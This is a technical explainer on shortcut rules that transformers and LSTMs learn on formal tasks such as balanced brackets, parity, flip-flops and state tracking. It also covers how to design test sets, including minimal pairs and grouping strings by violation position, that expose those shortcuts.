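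A two-layer network can perform the prefix test, but it may not use it. *An Algebra of Transformers* (2026) verifies the two-layer construction and expresses its result as two numbers at the last position, the first for the equal-count test and the second for the prefix test. A string is balanced exactly when both are zero. A network whose output layer read only the first number would be following the equal-count test. On Li and colleagues' training data, the second number is zero whenever the first is, so training does not push the network to read the second. It would if the data included strings with equal counts but brackets in the wrong order.

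The second number can also be very small. In a balanced string of 38 brackets followed by `)(`, the running total is below zero only at position 39, so the second average at the end is $1/(39 \times 40)$, or 1/1560. The smallest imbalance that the equal-count test has to detect at length 40 is 2/40, which is 78 times larger. Yang and colleagues point out that the smallest signal shrinks with the square of the length, so a transformer that turns it into a yes/no answer needs a threshold set for some maximum length. This could be one reason so many two-layer networks scored around 90% and so few rejected every test string. However, trained networks need not spread their attention evenly and may pick up a stronger signal.

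### What depth, weight decay and random choices changed

Adding a second layer had a large effect. Only about 2% of the two-layer networks scored below 20% on the test set, and none followed the first-symbol rule. A third layer did not help further. Three-layer networks' scores varied widely, and the largest cluster was 20 networks that scored below 10%. Li and colleagues note that earlier work also found that networks of medium depth favoured nested rules the most.

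The number of attention heads made no significant difference at any depth. The researchers kept the total number of parameters the same when they changed the number of heads, so this comparison tests how a layer divides its attention separately from network size.

Weight decay made networks with the same number of layers behave more alike, but which rule it favoured depended on depth. It made the equal-count test more common in networks with one or three layers, and favoured correct nesting in those with two. At the strongest setting, every two-layer network scored above 50%. People often describe weight decay as a preference for simple solutions, but that fits these results only if the simplest solution for a two-layer network differs from the simplest one for a network with one or three layers.

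Random seeds also affected the outcome. The 30 one-layer networks without weight decay differed only in their number of heads, their initial weights and the order of their training strings. Some followed the first-symbol rule on the test set, and others stayed close to the equal-count test. Since the number of heads had no significant effect, the seeds probably decided which rule a network followed. The data-order seed only shuffled the strings within each of the five passes, so every network trained on the same 200,000 strings. For two and three layers, every combination of depth and weight decay produced some networks in the high-scoring group and some outside it.

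Li and colleagues tested whether a statistical model could predict, from depth, number of heads and weight decay alone, which networks belonged to the high-scoring group. Their measure was the probability that the model ranked a randomly chosen member of the group above a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.95 when the data used to fit it included other networks with the same settings, but only 0.54 when the combination of depth and weight decay was missing from that data. The settings were therefore informative only after someone had trained and tested similar networks, whereas attention patterns on ordinary strings still had some predictive value for new settings.

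A test result therefore applies only to the network tested. If you retrain the network with a new seed, you need to test it again, even if the architecture, data and in-distribution accuracy are the same.

### Why LSTMs did better on the same data

Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs on these strings. All scored above 60% on the test set, so none followed the equal-count test. The researchers attribute the difference to the architecture and cite earlier studies in which recurrent networks favoured nested rules more than transformers did.

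This is plausible because an LSTM does not need a second layer to gather the violations. If the running total in its memory cell drops below zero, the LSTM can immediately record this in another part of its state and keep the record until the end of the string.

Li and colleagues' description of their LSTMs as consistently applying the nested rule is too strong for networks at the lower end of the range. A score of 60% is only about five percentage points above that of the first-symbol rule, and a network with that score accepts 40% of the strings it should reject. The LSTMs were also larger than the transformers, with around 250,000 parameters against 53,000 to 153,000, so architecture was not the only difference between them.

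Earlier experiments had shown that LSTMs can learn to count brackets. In 2019, Suzgun and colleagues trained simple RNNs, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs) on 10,000 balanced strings of up to 50 symbols. A GRU has gates like an LSTM but no separate memory cell. The networks had three hidden units for one bracket type and four for two types. The table gives the median accuracy over ten runs on new strings.

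| Network | One type, up to 50 symbols | One type, 52–100 symbols | Two types, up to 50 symbols | Two types, 52–100 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | 41.9% | 7.2% | 12.2% | 0.01% |
| GRU | 100% | 84.4% | 25.1% | 0.05% |
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 31.3% | 0.20% |

With one bracket type, nine of the ten LSTMs made no mistakes on the longer strings, and the tenth made one mistake in 5,000. An LSTM with a single hidden unit could also learn the task, and a plot of its state showed it counting up at each opening bracket and down at each closing one.

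The networks failed with two bracket types, where correct nesting requires a stack. Suzgun and colleagues also tried a language in which each type must balance separately but pairs may cross, as in `([)]`. One counter per type is enough to recognise this language exactly. LSTMs scored a median of 99.4% on the longer strings with two types and 98.1% with six. In a network trained on six types, six of the eight hidden units behaved like separate counters.

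These scores are not directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues, because the 2019 networks predicted the next symbol and were trained and tested only on balanced strings. Next-symbol prediction also makes violations easier to handle. After the first two symbols of `())(()`, for example, a correct network predicts that only an opening bracket is legal. The next symbol is a closing bracket, so a program comparing the string with the predictions can reject it there. The network doesn't have to remember the violation until the end of the string, as a recogniser does.

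In this format, transformers did as well as LSTMs with one bracket type. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, trained two-layer transformers and LSTMs on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 126. Both architectures scored 100% when every string began with a start symbol. Without that symbol, the transformer scored 98.9% on the longest strings and the LSTM 99.6%. The gap Li and colleagues found between the architectures is therefore unlikely to mean that transformers can't track a running total. Li and colleagues' training data never required the prefix test, and their recognisers had to detect and keep track of violations without help at each position.

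The choice of task can hide a shortcut in LSTMs too. Suzgun and colleagues warned that a network can supply a string's last closing bracket by keeping a separate counter for each bracket type. They trained an LSTM with four hidden units on this task, using two bracket types. It reached perfect accuracy after a couple of passes through the training data, and its internal state suggested a complex form of counting. LSTMs of the same size had a median accuracy of only 31.3% when they had to predict the legal symbols at every position.

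## Shortcuts on parity, automata and other formal tasks

Networks trained on other formal tasks can also reach near-perfect in-distribution accuracy and then fail when the test strings change. Many of these tasks amount to running a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed, finite set of states. It begins in a start state and reads a string one symbol at a time. Its next state depends only on its current state and the incoming symbol. If $q_t$ is the state after $t$ symbols and $\sigma_t$ is the $t$-th symbol, then

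$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t),$$

where the function $\delta$ is a fixed table. To recognise a language, the automaton accepts a string if it finishes in one of a chosen set of accepting states.

No finite automaton recognises the balanced strings, because every running total needs its own state and the total has no upper limit. If nesting is limited to four levels, six states are enough: one for each total from 0 to 4 and one for strings whose total has already fallen below 0 or risen above 4.

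### Two ways to compute parity

The parity language is the set of binary strings with an odd number of ones. Its automaton has two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", stays in the same state when it reads a 0 and switches when it reads a 1. The table shows its states as it reads 10110, a string that *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses as an example.

| Symbol read | (start) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
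|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | even | odd | odd | even | odd | odd |
| Ones so far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The automaton finishes in "odd", so the string is in the language.

You can also add up the symbols and take the remainder after dividing by 2. The sum here is 3 and the remainder is 1, which again means odd. The order of the additions doesn't matter, so this method doesn't have to process the string step by step. But the sum can be as large as the string is long, whereas the automaton only ever holds one of two values.

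The simple rules that do well on brackets have no counterpart for parity. A rule that ignores one position gives the same answer to any two strings that differ only there. Exactly one string in each such pair has an odd number of ones, so the rule is right on exactly half of all strings of a given length. Any shortcut a network learns must therefore use every position to score above 50% on uniform random strings.

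### Parallel shortcuts

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses "shortcut" to mean a way of saving time. A recurrent network needs $T$ steps to follow an automaton through $T$ symbols. A network has a shortcut if it outputs the automaton's exact state at every position of every string of length $T$, using a number of layers that grows more slowly than $T$. Because this parallel shortcut is exact, it is not a shortcut in the sense that matters for judging a network's answers.

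A network with very few layers could store the answer for every possible string in one enormous table. Liu and colleagues exclude this by looking only for parallel shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially with the length of the string.

Every finite automaton has a parallel shortcut whose depth grows with the logarithm of the length of the input. The network treats each symbol as an instruction for changing the state and combines instructions before computing the state they apply to. For parity, a 0 means "keep" and a 1 means "switch". Two switches combine into a keep, while a switch and a keep combine into a switch. The first layer combines neighbouring instructions into pairs, the next combines pairs into fours, and so on. A string of eight symbols takes three layers, and a string of 100 takes seven.

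The second result is that for many automata, the depth need not grow with input length. It relies on the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which states that an automaton can be broken into simple parts, much as a whole number can be factored into primes. Each part is either a counter that wraps around, as parity does, or a memory unit that holds a value until something overwrites it. A single transformer layer can implement either kind of part, and the number of layers needed to connect them depends on the number of states.

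This shortcut works for automata that mathematicians call solvable. An automaton that tracks the order of five objects through arbitrary rearrangements is not solvable. If a constant-depth transformer of reasonable size could do that task, two classes of circuits, $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$, could compute the same functions, which complexity theorists doubt.

### What transformers learned in training

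These theorems show only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata. The inputs were random sequences of 100 symbols, freshly drawn at each step, and the network had to give the automaton's state at every position. Training used at most a million sequences, far fewer than are possible, so memorising them would not have helped.

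For every automaton, some network exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences from the same distribution. The table gives the best accuracy over 20 runs, followed by the median.

| Task | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bracket types, nested up to four deep | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Parity | 99.8% / 83.0% | 100% / 80.9% | 99.7% / 84.9% | 100% / 99.3% |
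| Rearranging five objects | 11.8% / 11.0% | 19.7% / 16.5% | 51.8% / 37.6% | 99.9% / 99.1% |

On parity, the outcome depended heavily on luck. Two layers were enough for the best run, but a typical eight-layer run still got about 15% of the states wrong. Accuracy is the share of positions a network got right, not the share of whole sequences, so 99% still allows an average of one wrong state per sequence. The perfect bracket scores don't show that a network can recognise a violation, because every bracket sequence in the experiment was legal.

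The results show that shallow transformers can imitate automata in-distribution, but give less evidence of how they do it. Liu and colleagues looked at attention patterns in one task, where a marker moves left or right along a line and stops at the ends. They found heads that averaged over all earlier positions and heads that picked out the last time the marker reached an end, as in their own construction for this task. They do not claim that the trained networks match their constructions in general.

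### How an exact method becomes a brittle one

The networks that had done well on parity became less accurate as the share of ones moved further from the 50% used in training. Their accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. LSTMs kept perfect accuracy in both tests.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the transformers were counting the ones and then converting the count to a remainder. In their one-layer construction for parity, attention supplies the count, and the small network that follows it at each position works out whether the count is odd. The second step causes the trouble, because the correct output alternates between 0 and 1 as the count goes up, and a standard network of this kind has to represent each switch separately. In principle, the network can have enough units for every count up to $T$, but training only provides evidence about the counts that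 occur in the data.

We can calculate how well a partial solution can score, using a hypothetical recogniser that reads 100 symbols and gives one answer at the end. It handles counts from 35 to 65 correctly and guesses for every other count.

| Share of ones in the test strings | Strings with 35 to 65 ones | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 87% | 93% |
| 70% | 16% | 58% |
| 80% | under 0.1% | 50% |

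A recogniser like this would pass almost any in-distribution test, but it would score about 50% on random strings of length 200, which have around 100 ones. It uses every symbol, so the argument about rules that ignore a position doesn't apply to it. It is still a shortcut, because it looks up the count in an incomplete table.

Liu and colleagues' networks gave an output at every position, so their data also included small counts, near the start of each sequence. Their errors would therefore not match this table exactly. To recover the count, a network that averages would also have to combine the fraction of ones with the position, and a fraction of 20% is common after five symbols but extremely rare after 100. The researchers checked their explanation by sorting the results by the number of ones, and the transformers did fail on counts that were rare in training.

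Unfamiliar positions caused only part of the problem with longer sequences. Randomly shifting the position labels during training, so that training included every label used in the test, improved accuracy but did not make it perfect. Removing the labels had a similar effect.

A parallel shortcut can lead to a shortcut in the other sense, a rule that is right on the training distribution and wrong elsewhere. This happens when the parallel shortcut replaces the automaton's state with another intermediate quantity, such as a count, and training covers only part of that quantity's range. An LSTM that has learned the two-state automaton does not have this problem, because 100 symbols are enough to include every combination of state and symbol many times.

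More recent experiments partly support this account. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) tested transformers on strings longer than those in training, using a language whose strings contain an even number of a's, up to $2k$. Half of the strings outside the language had an odd number of a's and the other half had an even number above $2k$, so checking only one condition was not enough. Accuracy was nearly perfect for $k = 2$, where a complete table of counts has only five entries, and fell to 93.1% for $k = 4$ and 84.2% for $k = 8$. If half the test strings were in the language, checking only whether the count is even would have scored 75%. But a growing table of counts does not explain why accuracy then levelled off, with 85.6% at $k = 32$. On a comparable family of majority languages, the lowest score was 96.8%.

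### Why parity is hard for transformers

Parity is an extreme case of a function whose answer depends on every symbol. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, measure this dependence with average sensitivity. The sensitivity of a yes/no function at a given string is the number of positions where changing the symbol changes the answer. The average sensitivity, $as_n$, is the mean of this number over all $2^n$ strings of length $n$. The table gives its value at length 20 for parity and some other rules. For bracket languages, the two brackets replace 0 and 1.

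| Rule | Average sensitivity at length 20 |
|---|---|
| Parity | 20 |
| Equal-count test | 7.0 |
| Majority (more ones than zeros) | 3.5 |
| First symbol | 1 |
| Full definition of balance | 0.64 |

When an attention head spreads its weight evenly over $n$ positions, changing one symbol shifts its output only by an amount proportional to $1/n$. To compute parity, the network has to amplify this small difference into the opposite answer. It can do so with large weights or with layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers at each position and greatly enlarges small differences when those numbers are nearly equal. Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer computing parity needs more of this amplification as strings get longer.

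Strong amplification magnifies errors in the weights too. Suppose the correct answers are +1 and −1, and you change all of a trained network's weights by a tiny random amount. Hahn and Rofin prove that on sufficiently long strings, the average squared change in its output is at least about

$$\frac{as_n}{n},$$

minus a term that shrinks rapidly as the network gets wider. For parity this ratio is 1. A network that answered 0 to everything would differ from the correct answers by that same amount, so the tiny change can wipe out everything the network knew. For majority, the ratio tends to zero as strings get longer, and the theorem predicts no such problem.

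Training adjusts weights in small steps to reduce the error. The theorem implies that the weights that compute parity lie in a very narrow minimum of the error surface, which small steps can easily miss. The theorem also helps explain why networks fail on longer strings. A network may get close enough to an exact solution to handle strings of length 40, but its small deviation from that solution will ruin its answers at some greater length.

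Hahn and Rofin trained transformers to compute parity, majority, the first symbol and the mean on inputs of length 4 to 30, then perturbed the weights of the networks that had succeeded. For parity, the damage increased with length. For the other functions, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly changed with length.

They also tested which functions transformers tend to learn when several fit the training data. They assigned random labels to the 1,024 binary strings of length 10, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of them, and had the networks label the rest. The learned functions were less sensitive on average than the random functions that had produced the training labels, and training on fewer strings lowered their sensitivity further.

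A preference for low sensitivity would not by itself lead a network to the equal-count test for brackets. On uniform random strings, that test is about eleven times as sensitive as the full definition of balance, as the table above shows. Sensitivity would be quite different on typical training data. Networks trained on brackets usually see many more balanced strings than chance would produce, and changing any single bracket in a balanced string makes it unbalanced.

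The theory has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. It describes what happens as strings become very long, but doesn't predict the length at which difficulty begins. It covers only transformers without a mask that hides later positions. It describes the error surface, but not the path training takes across it. Still, *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) extends the argument to other tasks whose sensitivity grows in proportion to length, such as multiplication and finding a median.

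Liu and colleagues' near-perfect parity scores at length 100 don't necessarily contradict these findings, because they reported the best of 20 runs and trained their networks with the correct state at every position. Each training sequence therefore included the answers for all its shorter beginnings, which are much easier to learn. When they hid some of the states during training on the five-object task, transformers could fail to find a good solution, while LSTMs were unaffected.

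Until recently, it was not known how many layers a transformer needs to compute parity. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026) prove that one layer is not enough, because the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows more slowly with string length than that of parity. They put the minimum at two and give a four-layer construction that avoids several unrealistic assumptions of earlier constructions. Their result is consistent with Liu and colleagues' one-layer construction, which uses a wider network for longer strings, while the sensitivity limit applies to a single network that has to handle ever longer strings.

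### Flip-flops and rare errors

Parity is one of the two kinds of component in the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition. The same team studied the other kind, a memory unit, in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023). The strings consist of "write", "read" and "ignore" instructions, each followed by a bit. The bit after a "read" must equal the bit after the most recent "write". In the string `w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0`, the last bit has to be 0 because the only "write" stored a 0.

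A two-layer transformer can do this exactly, and an LSTM needs to store only one bit. Each training string had 256 instructions, starting with a "write" and ending with a "read". Of the instructions in between, 80% were "ignore" and the rest were split equally between "write" and "read". There were also two kinds of test strings, sparse ones with 98% "ignore" instructions and dense ones with 10%.

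Both kinds of test string can occur in the training distribution, but very rarely. In training strings, the chance that 100 instructions in a row contain no "write" is $0.9^{100}$, or about one in 38,000. In the sparse strings, it is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. A network that fails whenever it has to look back more than 100 instructions could therefore appear perfect on ordinary held-out strings.

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers with different sizes and settings. They could appear perfect on ordinary held-out strings but made occasional errors on the sparse and dense ones. Error rates varied between seeds and even within a single training run. Many adjustments to the architecture and training reduced the errors, some by a factor of ten or more, but only adding the rare kinds of strings to the training data came close to removing them. One-layer LSTMs trained on a twentieth as much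 data made no errors in any of 100 runs.

Looking only at recent symbols, a shortcut of the usual kind, does not explain the transformers' results. A network with a short memory would have to guess on most sparse strings, yet the transformers got most of them right. They also made mistakes on dense strings, where the last "write" is usually close by.

The difficulty here is putting nearly all of the attention on one position. High sensitivity is not the cause, since changing an ignored bit never changes the correct answer. According to Liu and colleagues, the weight on the right position may become too diluted among the others, or the head may attend strongly to a wrong "write", for example one near the start of the string. Training that encouraged sharper attention reduced dilution, but errors from attending to the wrong "write" remained.

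These errors fall somewhere between using a shortcut and executing the right method imprecisely. They are predictably more frequent on sparse or dense strings, but nobody has found a simple property that identifies which individual strings a network will get wrong.

The 2023 paper also tested pretrained language models of around ten billion parameters on flip-flop tasks written in ordinary words. The models could do the tasks from a few examples but made rare errors, which became more common as the text got longer.

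### A shortcut that predicts its own failures

For some tasks, researchers have worked out the network's rule well enough to predict where it will fail. In *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add one to a binary number. The usual method is to start at the right-hand end, change each 1 to a 0 until reaching a 0, and change that 0 to a 1, so 1011 becomes 1100.

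The researchers altered symbols and position information while the network was writing its answer and watched how the rest of the answer changed. When the network wrote numbers in the ordinary order, its method appeared to be the following:

1. Find where the final run of ones begins.
2. Copy everything before the 0 that precedes this run.
3. Write a 1, then write zeros until the answer has the planned length.

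This shortcut avoids passing a carry from digit to digit, and it gives the correct answer whenever there is a 0 to turn into a 1. It fails when every digit is a 1. For example, 111 plus one is 1000, which is one digit longer than the input. The position before the run of ones is outside the number, and the network writes 100 instead.

The network failed on every number of this kind. Zhang and colleagues report that 91% of all the network's failures were answers with one zero missing, the error that the flaw in their reconstructed method would produce. This figure is for digits in ordinary order and a relatively high learning rate. With a lower learning rate, the network followed the method less consistently on longer numbers. When the digits were in reverse order, it learned a different method.

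Only 17 of the numbers from 1 to 131,072, the largest range used for training, consist entirely of ones in binary. A network that got all 17 wrong and everything else right would score 99.99% on numbers drawn evenly from that range. The researchers found the flaw because they grouped their test numbers by how many ones the carry had to pass through.

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks to list the labels in a branching tree. In one task, the network had to list each node before the branches below it, and it succeeded on new trees. In the other, it had to list each node after its left branch and before its right, and it failed completely. The written form of the trees explains at least part of the difference. Suppose a tree has *a* at the top, *c* on the left and *t* on the right. Its written form gives the labels in the order *a*, *c*, *t*, which is already the answer to the first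 task. A network can solve that task exactly by copying the labels and skipping the brackets, so success on it is no evidence that the network can follow a tree. The answer to the second task is *c*, *a*, *t*, and producing it requires keeping track of the structure.

### State tracking in language models

Language model researchers call tasks like these state tracking, because the model has to follow a situation that changes step by step. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied rearrangements of three or five objects. They used GPT-2 and Pythia models, some pretrained on ordinary text and others starting from random weights. They then trained all the models on sequences of 100 rearrangements, with the correct order of the objects given after each one.

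Each model learned one of two methods. In one, which closely resembles the logarithmic-depth parallel shortcut, the model combines neighbouring rearrangements and then combines the results, so deeper layers cover longer stretches of the sequence.

The other method begins with a parity calculation. You can build any rearrangement from swaps of two objects, and the number of swaps for a given rearrangement is either always even or always odd. A whole sequence is odd if it contains an odd number of odd rearrangements. Knowing its parity rules out half of the possible final orders, leaving 3 of 6 for three objects and 60 of 120 for five. The right parity is necessary but not sufficient for the right answer, much as equal counts are for a balanced string. These models then worked out which of the remaining orders was correct by combining information in stages.

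Several kinds of evidence separate the two groups of models:

- The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the parity from the models' internal states. In models that used the parity method, this worked from fairly early layers on. In the others, it worked only at the last layer or not at all.
- They ran a model on a sequence with its first rearrangement changed, then restored part of its internal state from the original run. In models that used the parity method, restoring only some positions in the middle layers brought back part of the information about the correct order, but not its parity.
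- Early layers of these models contained attention heads that focused on the odd rearrangements. The other models had none.
- On longer sequences, the parity models continued to get the parity right after they had begun to get the full order wrong. In the other models, both failed at the same length.

The researchers caution that these patterns are what each method would produce but do not prove that a model carries out exactly that method.

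GPT-2 models divided about evenly between the two methods, whether or not they had been pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn the parity method when they started from random weights and the other method when pretrained. Model size made little difference. Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which method a model learned, just as seeds affected which rule a network followed on brackets. Models that used the parity method generally did worse on longer sequences, apparently because the method's second stage was fragile.

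The models that used the parity method learned parity across all 100 steps before they could reliably give the full order. They received the correct answer at every step, as Liu and colleagues' networks had, so their success with parity is less surprising than Hahn and Rofin's results would suggest.

Every model in that study was trained on the task, so its findings do not show how a language model handles a state-tracking problem given in a prompt. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests this with a benchmark called StateBench, which presents each problem in six formats and takes a model's best score. Even so, pretrained models did worse than models trained on the tasks and fell short of what is possible in theory. They all scored at chance on the most general class of finite automata, at every length. Four recent commercial models, Claude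 Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, also struggled with long sequences from the harder classes.

Scores like these show that the models fail, but not which rule they follow instead. The pretrained models' results also depended heavily on how the problem was written, so a low score in a single format may reflect that format as much as the model's ability to track state.

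## Choosing test strings that tell the rules apart

Strings on which a shortcut and the full definition disagree are rare in random data, so a useful test set includes many of them, scored separately from the rest.

### Four groups of strings

For balanced brackets, you can sort the test strings into four groups. The table shows how a network would score on each group if it checked only that a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one. The strings have length 20. Half are balanced, and the other half are a random sample of unbalanced strings.

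| Group | Short example | Share of test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal counts | `(()(` | 41.9% | 100% |
| Equal counts, closing bracket first | `))((` | 4.5% | 100% |
| Equal counts, opening bracket first, fails the prefix test | `())(` | 3.7% | 0% |
| Balanced | `(())` | 50.0% | 100% |
| All strings | | | 96.3% |

This network gets every string in the third group wrong, but a test set of 1,000 strings would contain only about 37 of them, so the average looks like the score of a network that has nearly learned the language. The balanced group also needs its own score, because a network that rejected every string would get 100% on the other three groups.

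Other simple rules produce other patterns. Splitting the third group by its last symbol separates all the rules scored earlier.

| Group | First symbol | Equal count | Equal count and first symbol | Equal count and both end symbols | Full definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal counts | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equal counts, closing bracket first | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
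| Opening bracket first, fails the prefix test, ends with an opening bracket | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Opening bracket first, fails the prefix test, ends with a closing bracket | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Balanced | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Li and colleagues' test set mixes the three groups of unbalanced strings that have equal counts, so the first-symbol rule scores about 55% on it. If the strings were scored separately by first symbol, the rule would get 100% on one group and 0% on the other, a result that is much harder to explain another way. If a network scores 60% within one of these groups, it isn't following any of the listed rules consistently, and the group may need to be split again.

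You can build the groups as follows.

1. Shuffle equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.
2. Calculate the running total and put the string in its group. At length 20, about 50% of the shuffled strings begin with a closing bracket, 24% fall in the third row of the table, 17% in the fourth and 9% are balanced.
3. Continue until every group has the same number of strings, for example 1,000. Leave out repeats and strings from the training data.
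4. Draw the strings with unequal counts separately, using the same lengths.

Matching the lengths matters because a model can otherwise use length to get the answer. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) used bracket strings of up to 500 symbols to test language models that write out intermediate steps. Their unbalanced strings were one symbol shorter than the balanced ones, so a model could have answered correctly just by checking whether the length was odd.

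The researchers looked for this shortcut by counting the answers that contained the word "stack". Almost all the answers from the larger models did, so those models plausibly used a stack. But a model can mention a stack and still base its answer on something else. Unbalanced strings with the same length and equal counts would have tested for the shortcut directly.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is a balanced string and an unbalanced one that share every feature a shortcut might use. One example is `(())()` and `())(()`. Both have three brackets of each kind, begin with an opening bracket and end with a closing one. They also contain the same adjacent pairs: `()` twice, and `((`, `))` and `)(` once each. A network that relies only on these features must classify both strings the same way.

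You can make such pairs by swapping an opening bracket with a later closing one, leaving the string's first and last symbols unchanged. The swap lowers the running total by 2 from the first swapped position up to just before the second, so the new string is unbalanced exactly when the original total was 0 or 1 somewhere in that stretch. In `(())()`, swapping the second and fourth symbols changes the totals at positions 2 and 3 from 2 and 1 to 0 and −1.

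A network should get credit for a pair only when it gets both strings right. A rule that gives both strings the same answer then scores 0%, although it labels half the individual strings correctly. Random guessing scores 25%.

Some pairs are easier to tell apart than others. The string `())(()` can also be paired with `()()()`, but that balanced string has no doubled brackets, so a network could separate the two by looking for `))`.

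A single pair of test strings can be enough to show that a network with a perfect score hasn't learned the language. *Exploring Attention Patterns and Neural Activations in Transformer Architectures for Sequence Classification* (Molinolo De Ferrari, 2024), a student thesis, reports 100% accuracy for a transformer on strings with one bracket type. The network had no position encoding, which tells a transformer where each symbol stands, and no mask to hide later symbols. Without either, it can't distinguish two orderings of the same brackets, so it must give `(())()` and `())(()` the same answer, although only the first is balanced.

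The strings in that experiment had at most 16 symbols. If half were balanced strings of length 16 and half were random unbalanced ones, a network that ignores order could score at most 91.1%. The test set must therefore have lacked strings like `))((`. A default setting in the program that generated the data may explain this: it resets the random number generator to the same starting point before making each string. Unless another part of the code changed that setting, the program would have produced the same unbalanced string every time for a given length.

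Minimal pairs also work for language models, which assign probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting strings. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model gives the well-formed string in each pair a higher probability. It creates the other string by swapping or replacing brackets, checks that the result is ill-formed, and varies the distance between swapped brackets to separate local errors from long-range ones. Random guessing scores 50% on this kind of test. A model can pass even if no single probability cutoff separates all balanced strings from all unbalanced ones.

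### Where the first violation falls

Among unbalanced strings with equal counts, most violations come early. Suppose a string of length $2n$ first fails the prefix test at position $2k+1$. The first $2k$ symbols must form a balanced string, the next symbol is a closing bracket, and the remaining symbols can come in any order. The number of such strings is therefore

$$C_k\binom{2n-2k-1}{n-k},$$

where $C_k$ is the number of balanced strings of length $2k$. At length 20, 14.5% of these strings fail at the third symbol and 7.7% at the fifth, besides the 55% that begin with a closing bracket.

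A network could exploit this by checking for equal counts and applying the prefix test only to the first five symbols. It would reject 77% of the unbalanced strings with equal counts and score 98.1% on the test set with random unbalanced strings.

A test set can expose this rule if it has equal numbers of strings for each position of the first violation. You can make each string by joining a balanced string of length $2k$, a closing bracket, and a shuffle of the remaining $n-k$ opening and $n-k-1$ closing brackets.

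If accuracy falls as the violation moves to the right, the network may be checking only the beginning of the string, or it may be checking every position but losing weak signals. The following two strings help separate these explanations. Both have equal counts, the usual end symbols, and their first violation at position 5.

| String | Positions where the total is below zero | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|
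| `()())(()()()` | 5 | −1 |
| `()())))(((()` | 5 to 9 | −3 |

In the two-layer construction described earlier, the second string produces a violation signal at the last position about 6.6 times as strong as the first string's. A network that accepts the first string and rejects the second is probably detecting violations too weakly. If it accepts both but rejects strings that fail at the first or third symbol, it is more likely checking only the beginning.

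### Nesting depth

The nesting depth of a balanced string is the highest value its running total reaches. Random balanced strings tend to be shallow. At length 20, 59% of the 16,796 balanced strings never go deeper than 4, and only 18 reach a depth of 9 or 10. Testing deep nesting therefore requires choosing deep strings deliberately and reporting accuracy at each depth.

With one bracket type, a depth test shows whether the network can handle running totals larger than those in its training data. With several types, it also shows whether the network can remember which brackets are still open.

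Depth tests on balanced strings alone can't expose a rule that checks only necessary conditions, because such a rule accepts every balanced string. For example, the test set in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) consists of all the balanced strings of up to 10 symbols (65, counting the empty string). This set can be informative about a network that predicts symbols one at a time, but a recogniser that used only the equal-count test would get a perfect score on it.

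Each deep string therefore needs an unbalanced partner. To create one, the two swapped brackets must span a point where the running total is 0 or 1. The deepest string, ten opening brackets followed by ten closing ones, has no partner with the same first and last symbols, because any one swap that unbalances it changes at least one of them.

### Length

Longer strings test whether a network's method works beyond the lengths in its training data. A failure doesn't show that the method was a shortcut, because the network could have failed for several other reasons.

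One possible cause is the position encoding. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained transformers of three sizes with nine position encodings and five seeds each. They trained on problems of sizes 8 to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256. For one bracket type without a depth limit, at least one network scored above 90% at every test size. In a separate experiment with only one encoding, no network remained accurate as the size grew, even though the researchers trained new networks at each size. The two experiments also differed in other ways, but the researchers found that the encoding strongly affected performance on longer inputs and that different tasks needed different encodings.

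The training task can also cause the failure. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, trained LSTM language models on strings with two bracket types and limited depth. Only some of the models had to predict where each string ended. All the models chose closing brackets perfectly at the training lengths. On strings about ten times longer, with up to six levels of nesting, the median score was 98% for models that didn't predict the end and 68% for those that did.

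In the models that predicted the end of the string, the states changed steadily with position. On strings longer than those in training, the states moved into ranges the models had never used. Newman and colleagues suggest that this interfered with the models' record of open brackets. A shortcut in the nesting rule would not explain why removing the end marker helped so much.

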